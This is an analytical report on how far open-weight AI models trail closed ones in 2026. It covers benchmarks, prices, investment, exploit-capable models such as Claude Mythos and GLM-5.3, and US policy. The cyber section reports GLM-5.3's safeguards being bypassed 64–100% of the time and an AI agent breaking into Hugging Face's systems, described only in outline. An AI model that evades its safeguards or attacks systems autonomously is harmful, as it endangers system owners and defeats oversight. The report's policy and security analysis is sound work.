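A small change in score can also change the lag substantially. On Epoch AI's scale, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. If K2.6 had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would have matched it in August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, is far wider than two points. Errors in different models' scores are probably somewhat correlated, so the lag is less uncertain than that range suggests, but a single release is still weak evidence of the gap.

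### Why the estimates differ

Averages over several models are steadier than estimates from one. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026. An earlier edition of the same analysis gave three months.

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month gap uses data from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks that models can handle. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's estimate implies that the best closed model can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. For example, if the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

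*How far behind is open-source AI?* applied Raschka's method to Artificial Analysis's other index, the Intelligence Index. It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, lagged by 3.4 months. Only 23 of the 324 open models it tracked set a new record for open models when they came out.

The longest estimate of the gap comes from an analysis of 17 tests that covers models released through spring 2026. It set score thresholds on each test, usually five points apart, and counted the months between the first closed and the first open-weight model to cross each one, which gave about 110 measurements. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions the testers kept private.

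| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, for Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 64 days |
| Raschka, for Kimi K3 at release | Artificial Analysis's Progress Index | 95 days |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, for GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Many tests combined into one score | 4 months |
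| Mozilla | Length of task a model can handle | 4.4 months |
| Analysis of 17 tests, public questions | Nine separate tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 tests, private questions | Eight separate tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private test results is most likely due to tuning. A developer can train on problems that resemble a public test, or fail to remove the test's questions from its training data. Closed developers can do this too, but a start-up that relies on a good launch to get noticed has more to gain from a high public score than a company with millions of paying customers, who will complain if the model disappoints them.

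Some of the difference may come from how testers run private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often use an outside host for a Chinese model instead of its developer's service, and models sometimes perform slightly worse on outside hosts. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could have raised its models' scores. Both problems would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. But developers train on the general kinds of task that tests contain, so open-weight models may be even further behind on work that is unlike any test.

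Two indexes from the same company can produce different rankings. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. The only closed model that scored higher was Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. On that index, Raschka's calculation would have to start from Opus 5.5's release date, which would change the 64-day figure.

A test also stops showing differences between models once most of them answer nearly every question correctly, so the gap between open and closed models seems to vanish. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras and compares models on the tests that mattered in each. The first era runs from 2022 to 2024, when, in the firm's view, Meta's Llama 2 became the first open model to approach the frontier.

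The estimates also disagree about the trend. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, and has narrowed since. In the analysis of 17 tests, the gap was smallest with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and grew afterwards. These starting points are less than a month apart, so anyone who claims that open models are catching up or falling behind should specify which one they are using.

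The estimates cover only released models. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private, and Moonshot must also have had K3 for some time before July. If closed developers keep their models internal for longer than open developers do, their lead in research is larger than any of the published lags. The published figures are still the right ones for customers, who can use only released models.

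In late 2026, open models seem to lag closed ones by about two to four months on familiar tasks such as programming. On unfamiliar work, the lag could well be twice as long. The private-test figures predate K3, so K3 and K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap on unfamiliar work too, but their high scores come mostly from public tests and are not enough to show it.

### Prices and use

In Mozilla's comparison of list prices on 1 September, the best open-weight model scored three points lower on the Intelligence Index than the leading closed model and cost 60% as much. It scored two points lower than Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much.

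Both comparisons soon went out of date. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, then cut these prices to $2 and $10 for K3.1 Pro. Willison points out that the new price was half that of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as that of GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. Open-weight models are therefore not always cheaper. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the old level. Price per token is only a rough measure of cost, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another to finish the same job.

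Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell to about one-sixtieth of its starting level in 45 months, halving roughly every seven and a half months. Competition from open-weight models probably contributed, along with better chips and methods.

Open-weight models now lead in usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. On 3 August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of text requests, after Google had been first for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But people use OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them. A business with an OpenAI or Anthropic contract sends its requests directly to that developer, so these figures probably overstate open-weight models' share of the whole market.

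In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. However, open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, meaning a finished product or service that people rely on.

Mozilla attributes the gap to the tools used to run open models rather than to the models. The developers' complaints mostly support this. Only 17% said that open models performed too poorly, while 24% mentioned maintenance and 23% mentioned the difficulty of deploying them. But the most common complaint, at 27%, was the cost of computing, which better tools can only partly fix. Developers of closed models also sell them with security certificates and privacy guarantees that someone running an open model has to arrange separately. Some of the gap may not be due to obstacles, since people often download a free model just to try it.

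A closed developer can therefore keep customers after an open-weight model matches its scores. Many of them are paying for a reliable service and for support when something goes wrong.

### Whether open models starve closed laboratories of investment

K3 revived an argument that open release slows AI progress by taking money from frontier companies. Dean Ball, who supports open models but works at OpenAI, wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". He aimed the point at people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and also support open models.

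Lambert largely agreed in Interconnects. A strong free model forces closed developers to lower their prices, leaving them less profit to spend on the next model. Investors also expect lower future profits, so they pay less for shares and the companies can raise less money. Lambert thinks both effects are real but too weak to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the most valuable companies in the world.

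He also thinks the slowdown would do more good than harm. It would give people more time to deal with the problems that new models create, and it would leave less power with a few companies. Cheap open models would spread AI through the rest of the economy as ordinary businesses adapted them for their own work. That would take longer than selling a finished tool to programmers, but it could eventually be worth more. The one weakness Lambert sees is that customers may prefer a much better general model to an adapted one if closed models get too far ahead.

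The size of the lag matters a lot to Ball's argument. As an invented example, suppose a closed model costs $2 billion to develop and earns an extra $400 million a month until an open-weight model matches it. It would earn an extra $3.2 billion over an eight-month lag, enough to recover its cost, but only $1.6 billion over a four-month lag. Whether the model is a good investment could therefore depend on whether public or private tests measure the lag more accurately.

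The calculation is too pessimistic about closed developers for two reasons. Mozilla's production figures suggest that a closed model keeps earning money after an open one matches it. The developer also usually has a better model to sell by then. Anthropic's customers had Claude Opus 5.5 before Moonshot published the weights of a model that matched Fable 5.1. Interconnects describes this as a permanent game of catch-up, in which open models make tasks cheap once they can do them, while the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible. Closed developers keep this advantage only while customers have more valuable tasks to give their models. If most customers decided that a six-month-old model was good enough, closed developers would be competing on price.

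There is little direct evidence that strong open releases have deterred investors. SoftBank agreed to lead OpenAI's $40 billion funding round only two months after DeepSeek published R1. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such releases drive investors away, though it is only one deal, and OpenAI might have raised even more without R1.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how yields on US bonds (the interest rates that investors earn by holding them) changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, most of which were closed models. Long-term yields tended to fall after a release and stay lower for weeks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* extended the method to more open-weight models and found that long-term yields rose after those releases. The pattern was similar for government, corporate and inflation-protected bonds.

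This suggests that investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently, but it is a poor test of Ball's argument. If investors had expected open releases to reduce spending on AI, the simplest prediction would be lower yields, since companies would need to borrow less. The studies found the opposite. But yields also depend on expected growth, inflation and central banks, and there have been so few major releases that other news in the same weeks could have affected the result. Share prices for OpenAI and Anthropic would have been a much more direct measure, but neither company was publicly traded at the time.

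A more useful study would compare closed developers' fundraising terms before and after strong open releases, and check whether those developers then cut training spending. Until someone does that, Ball's argument is plausible in theory, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Any slowdown would probably affect open developers too. Lambert suspects that Chinese laboratories spend less partly because catching up is cheaper than discovering what works. Moonshot has also improved its own methods, and estimates that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. But if falling profits led OpenAI and Anthropic to try fewer expensive ideas, Moonshot would have fewer successful ones to follow and would have to pay for more of the failures itself.

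## Models that can attack software: closed Claude Mythos and open GLM-5.3

The lag between closed and open-weight models affects security as well as profits. In April 2026, Anthropic let only about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Less than five months later, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which can do much of the same work.

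### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to find and fix flaws in their own software. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws.

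Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The launch partners used the model through hosted services for defensive work, and nobody received the weights. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. It also promised $4 million to open-source security groups.

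On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic wanted defenders to be ready by then. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, but it knew of no developer with safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

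Access has since widened, although US export controls at one point cut off access to Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored the model to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. Security teams and life scientists can now apply to use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, which costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview did. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

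Project Glasswing limited sales of a model whose weights Anthropic would have kept private anyway, as it does for all its Claude models. That makes it better evidence of a fear of misuse than OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private, which also protected OpenAI's revenue. The evidence is not conclusive, because the restriction brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and the company may not have had enough chips to serve everyone.

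### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, calls the ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. Both accounts could be true if Z.ai trained the model to find flaws and it also became much better at exploiting them.

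Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders. It claimed its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws and offered to scan open-source projects for more. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Both figures come from the companies, and finding a flaw protects users only once it is fixed.

### Epoch's test on Firefox

Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so anyone can read a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. An attacker who can work out what the fix repairs has a short time to attack people still using the old version. Turning a fix into an attack used to take a lot of time and expertise.

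In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and colleagues at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this without help. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

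The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments to build a realistic offline copy of the setting. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions, which may be closer to what a newcomer would pay. An attacker who had already done the preparation would pay much less for the next version.

The study has other limits. The attacks on the most recent versions needed another, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Epoch also spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts to attack Google's Chrome browser, but they failed. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

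Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview to repair Firefox for months by then. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the developers' improved methods as well as more capable models. Early access clearly helped Mozilla, but it did not stop GLM-5.3 from exploiting the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Finding flaws faster may give attackers more published fixes to study, unless updates also go out faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but each of Epoch's successful attacks took less than two days.

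### What a developer controls after release

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' prompts and the model's responses for 30 days to check for misuse. It can block a customer, and if someone finds a way around a safeguard, it can fix the problem for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model completely, as the interruption to Mythos 5 showed. But a customer may still hide what they are doing or find a request that the safeguards miss.

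Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Even if it publishes a safer version, people can keep using the original.

The safeguards that came with GLM-5.3 were also weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits if customers think its models are safer than Z.ai's. But Epoch, which has no such interest, triggered no refusals from Z.ai or any other host during its Firefox attacks, though it described the work as a security exercise.

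### What others gain from the weights

Hugging Face provides the clearest example of the benefits. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of its systems. OpenAI later traced the attack to internal tests that ran models with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face needed to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. It completed the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

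Hugging Face ran the model itself, which also let it keep the records away from any other AI company. Those records could have revealed weaknesses in its systems. Other security teams need the same privacy when they work with private code or reports of unfixed flaws. Teams that run a model themselves must also control access to it and watch for misuse, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out. Nobody has compared how well different models would have handled the Hugging Face records, so the case mainly shows the value of a model that does not refuse the work.

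With open weights, outside researchers can check without asking the developer whether a proposed safeguard survives further training, and users can keep a version that the developer has withdrawn. Some open-weight models are also much cheaper. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, at advertised prices, running a long simulated attack would cost $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19, a small charity could afford to test its own systems, but a criminal could also afford to attack many others.

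### The marginal risk of each model

Marginal risk, the harm a release adds, depends on what people could already use. The natural comparison for GLM-5.3 is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had published a month earlier. The table gives scores from Z.ai's model page.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym (finding known flaws, out of 100) | ExploitGym (exploits built within six hours, out of 869 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
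| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was little better at finding flaws than models people could already download, but it built almost twice as many exploits as K3, a larger step than OpenAI reported for gpt-oss in 2025. Tests by the security company Irregular also suggest a real increase. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company has recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

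The closed models in the table are better at building exploits, but an attacker cannot easily use that ability. When the US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3 against American closed models, it switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. Comparing GLM-5.3 with those test scores would therefore understate how much it helps someone whom Anthropic and OpenAI would refuse.

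On the other hand, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further post-training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. A government agency with enough chips and skilled staff could have tried the same. The release of GLM-5.3 probably made more difference to less capable attackers, who could not have done this training themselves.

How much attackers would have gained from the weights of Mythos Preview depends on when Anthropic published them. In April, the weights would have given attackers something that, according to Anthropic, no other model offered. By September, attackers could download GLM-5.3, so publishing Mythos Preview would have added less, though it might still have added something. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, roughly level with the best closed models in early 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

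Lambert wrote in Interconnects in July that publishing Mythos's weights at that point would have done relatively little harm, though he admitted there were few public tests. Epoch's later study gives a reason to doubt this, but it tested what a model can do and did not measure how many people criminals have harmed. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, though Axios does not connect the attack to GLM-5.3.

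### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

Keeping a model closed protects people only if it delays attackers more than defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, by Daniel Commey, examines this with an economic model of three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, can steal a closed model, build their own or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public. Defenders include companies, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

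Suppose a developer withholds a model. Sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at rate λ_S per year and defenders at rate λ_D, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer had released the model instead, everyone would have had it from the start. What release adds for a group after t years is therefore

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

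where q is how useful the model is to that group. A group that would soon have found a substitute anyway gains little from release.

Commey's main result is that withholding a model gives sophisticated attackers an advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This does not settle whether to release the model, because opportunistic attackers rarely find substitutes and so would gain almost the full value of a release. Some of the harm may also be permanent, since nobody can recall the weights.

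Here are two examples over one year, with q set to 1 for both groups. The first column uses Commey's rates, and the second swaps them. The 0.30 for other harm is invented, and the totals give a unit of added capability the same weight whoever gets it.

| | Withholding helps | Withholding harms |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers' average wait for a substitute | 5 years (λ_S = 0.2) | 8 months (λ_S = 1.5) |
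| Defenders' average wait | 8 months (λ_D = 1.5) | 5 years (λ_D = 0.2) |
| What release adds for defenders | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| What release adds for sophisticated attackers | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Opportunistic misuse and permanent harm | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Net effect of release | −0.90 | +0.30 |

In the second case, the attackers would probably have found a substitute within the year, so withholding the model mostly deprives defenders of it. But if opportunistic misuse and permanent harm totaled more than about 0.60, withholding would be better even then. So the argument that serious attackers will get the technology anyway also needs an estimate of what everyone else would do with it.

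Commey also compares four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with very few restrictions. Under his baseline assumptions, early access for defenders does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with very few restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the range of assumptions he chose, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range, permanent control was best in 32%. Nobody has measured the real rates for attackers or defenders.

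### Whether a few months are enough

Lambert calls the lag between closed and open-weight models a "natural buffer". If the most capable models appear first as closed services, defenders can use them to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something similar. He expects open-weight models to reach every important level of capability eventually, regardless of the law, so he thinks the lag is best spent preparing. He warns that a lag of three, six or even nine months is very short.

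Commey's work includes a formula for how likely such a head start is to succeed. Let μ be the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that a typical defender is protected before the model becomes public, and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute, is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and sophisticated attackers about a year. Mythos Preview's partners had about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, which gives them a 54% chance of being ready in time. If defenders took a year on average, that chance would fall to 27%. Z.ai gave its own partners two weeks, which would give them only a 9% chance, even at the five-month average. The calculation treats GLM-5.3 as equal to Mythos Preview, so it slightly understates Anthropic's head start.

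Repairs are probably slow. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test an update before they install it, in case it crashes their systems, and that many updates require them to switch those systems off for a while. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet repaired. Anthropic wrote in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. A model that is better at finding flaws does not remove that bottleneck, though some partners were also using Mythos Preview to write the fixes.

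The buffer also helps only defenders who can use the closed model in the meantime. By June Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of the hundreds of thousands it thought would need access. That share understates how many people were protected, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others rely on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a local hospital with its own unusual software would still have had to wait.

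The lag may also be getting shorter. Anthropic's June forecast implied that similar models would arrive between December 2026 and June 2027, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months after the forecast. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that earlier open models, including GLM-5.2, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders whose plans need a year of warning are therefore unlikely to get it.

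### Who decides who gets access

Restricted access lets the developer decide who can use a model for research. Konwinski objects that universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI but can hardly use the best systems built on them. Project Glasswing partly supports his complaint. Anthropic chose the partners and set the security requirements, and the launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. A university group that wanted to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview, or develop a defence the company had not thought of, needed Anthropic's permission to use the model.

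Anthropic argues that the same skills serve attackers and defenders, and that it still lacked safeguards that could reliably distinguish the two. In the meantime, it gave priority to organisations that could protect the most people. It also planned to admit more safety testers and maintainers of open-source software, and has since opened applications to security teams more generally. These are good reasons to restrict access temporarily, but they do not explain why a company that sells the model should choose who gets it.

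Commey points out that a developer's interests can differ from the public's, whether it restricts a model or releases it. Restricting access protects a company's revenue and keeps its customers dependent, whether or not it gives defenders useful time. Publishing the weights can win users and weaken a competitor, while any attacks harm other people. Anthropic may therefore restrict too much and Z.ai too little, even if both believe they are helping defenders.

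An outside body could choose who gets access without anyone publishing the weights. For emergencies, Commey suggests two narrower arrangements, in which organisations that run essential services keep an approved model on their own computers, or a provider relaxes its safeguards for identified responders and reviews their work afterwards. Either could have helped Hugging Face in July, but an independent researcher who was not responding to an attack would still need someone's permission.

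## The United States and Chinese open-weight models in 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that favoured open models but left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It argued that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a closed developer, and could spread American technology abroad. A year later most of the best open-weight models were Chinese, and officials were looking for ways to discourage Americans from using them.

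### From the Action Plan to the disclosure proposal

The administration was divided from the start over whether to restrict Chinese models. According to Axios reporting quoted by Interconnects, officials considered at least four measures, mostly in 2025: putting the models' developers on the Entity List, an export blacklist; issuing a security advisory; making American companies that host the models liable for breaches; and using rules meant to protect technology supply chains. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) explains that these plans stalled because other officials worried about the effect on innovation.

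Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

By the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next month, several opponents of stricter controls had left the government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that some listings seemed certain. But officials had come to prefer gradual discouragement to a ban, through government purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and publicity about security flaws. One source told Axios that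 this would be "slower and more durable".

AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from 20 November, reports that officials had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it had much support or what legal form it would take.

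### What each measure could reach

| Measure | Legal mechanism | Whom it would bind | Effect on weights already downloaded | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Export licences | Anyone sending controlled goods or technology to a listed firm | None directly | Z.ai is listed; officials held off on DeepSeek |
| Treasury sanctions | Emergency economic powers | Americans who deal with the firm | Could block payments and licence agreements | Threatened in July |
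| Security advisory | None | Nobody | Might persuade some users to stop | Agencies issued one on distillation in September |
| Liability for hosts | An executive order, which would need support from existing law | American companies that host Chinese models | Could make hosting too risky | Considered |
| Supply-chain rule | Commerce Department powers over technology from foreign adversaries | American sellers and users | Could forbid further use | Drafted in 2025 |
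| Disclosure | Undecided | Companies that use Chinese models | Would cover copies still in use | Under discussion in November |
| Limits on overseas computing | Export licences | Suppliers and operators of data centres abroad | None | In force since 19 November |

The Entity List restricts what people can send to a company, so adding a laboratory to it would not cut off American access to the laboratory's models, contrary to what Axios's source said. The Commerce Department had already listed Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu, and anyone in the United States could still download its model GLM-5.3.

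Treasury sanctions on Moonshot would have a larger effect, because they would generally bar Americans from doing business with the company. Large hosts would be most affected, since they need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and sanctions could make that agreement illegal. The effect on companies that use K3 only internally is less clear.

The supply-chain powers come closest to a ban. In 2024 the Commerce Department used them to stop sales and updates of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, though it did not penalise people who kept their copies. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a language model keeps working, so a similar rule for Kimi would have to forbid its use. Inspectors would have trouble finding a model that runs on a company's own computers. Another obstacle is that these powers, like most sanctions, rest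 on an emergency law that exempts "informational materials". In 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok, but it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

A disclosure rule would avoid the problem of past downloads, since it would depend on which models a company uses today. But many companies may not know which models they use. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so a business that uses Cursor may be relying on a Chinese model without having chosen one. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained". A rule would have to specify how much retraining makes a model American, if any amount does. The federal government might also have something to disclose, because Reuters found in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to search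 proposed regulations.

The computing measure is the most likely to affect Chinese developers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that extends licensing to AI chips in other companies' overseas data centres, where Chinese developers have been renting Nvidia chips they cannot import. On 24 November the Commerce Department also blacklisted a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed, a data-centre business, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The department objected to the suspected diversion of chips to China, not to Qwen.

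The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. An open model's lag behind the frontier grows until the next release, so doubling the interval would add about three months to the average lag if Moonshot were the only open developer and each new release were as close to the frontier as before. Other developers' releases would probably reduce this increase, unless the same rule slowed them too.

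### Who argued for what

In late July about 25 technology companies and organisations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, arguing that American leadership depends on open models that developers everywhere can use. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Hugging Face and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, according to Prior (2026) in Foreign Policy Journal. Most of them sell something that open models make more valuable. Nvidia sells chips, Dell servers and Microsoft cloud computing, while the investors own shares in start-ups that save money by using cheap models.

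The dispute over Kimi K3 prompted the letter, but the text did not mention China, so a company could sign it to support American open models without defending Chinese ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did defend Chinese models. He told Axios that American firms should be free to use them and that fears of hidden backdoors were misplaced.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign at first. According to Prior, both had been lobbying for tighter limits on open-weight releases, and Uren cites a source close to the administration who said that the leading laboratories or their allies asked for a ban every three to five months. OpenAI signed within days, and in September it asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, including tests that a model must pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The two positions are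 compatible in principle, but such tests could be much harder for open developers, who cannot rely on a hosted service's filters to pass them.

Neither Anthropic nor Amazon signed. Amazon's absence is hard to explain with the complement argument, since the company sells cloud computing and published Ergo four months later. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it had reasons to stay out of the debate.

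American businesses that use Chinese models mostly want to save money. The heads of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, and Lindy, an AI start-up, are among those who have said so publicly, according to Slashdot. *Has the AI race shifted* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) puts the cost per task of DeepSeek's V4 Flash at 60% below that of GPT-5.6 Luna, a slightly higher-scoring OpenAI model, even after OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%.

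The security agencies have no product to sell, but they are held responsible for attacks they fail to prevent and would not pay the higher AI bills that a ban would impose on businesses. This may make them more willing to accept those costs.

### How much Chinese developers gained from distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Distilling a closed model to build a competitor usually breaks its terms of use, but companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models or models they have permission to use.

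Just Security traces American companies' complaints about unauthorised distillation to 2024, when Microsoft's researchers saw people thought to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service. In February 2026 American laboratories said such distillation was happening on an industrial scale, and Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. Kratsios repeated the charge in an April memo, alleging that groups based mostly in China used proxy accounts to avoid detection and got around models' safeguards (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

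The most detailed public accusation of distillation came in September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises it. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had exchanged billions of tokens with American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024. They also alleged that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought Beijing tacitly encouraged it but did not direct it.

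These figures are better evidence of how much data was collected than of how much it mattered. If a developer collected 10 billion tokens of answers and used 15 trillion tokens in its main training run, the answers would equal less than 0.1% of the tokens in that run. They could still matter a great deal, because developers use such data mainly in post-training, where a small set of good examples can teach a model to reason or use tools. Neither the number of requests nor the share of tokens shows how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without the answers.

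Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation contributed to K3 "to a relatively small degree" at most. He points to Moonshot's own advances in model design, some of which built on published academic work, and thinks changes in training methods are making distillation less useful. Dean Ball of OpenAI also wrote that distillation could not account for K3's performance. His view carries extra weight because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite.

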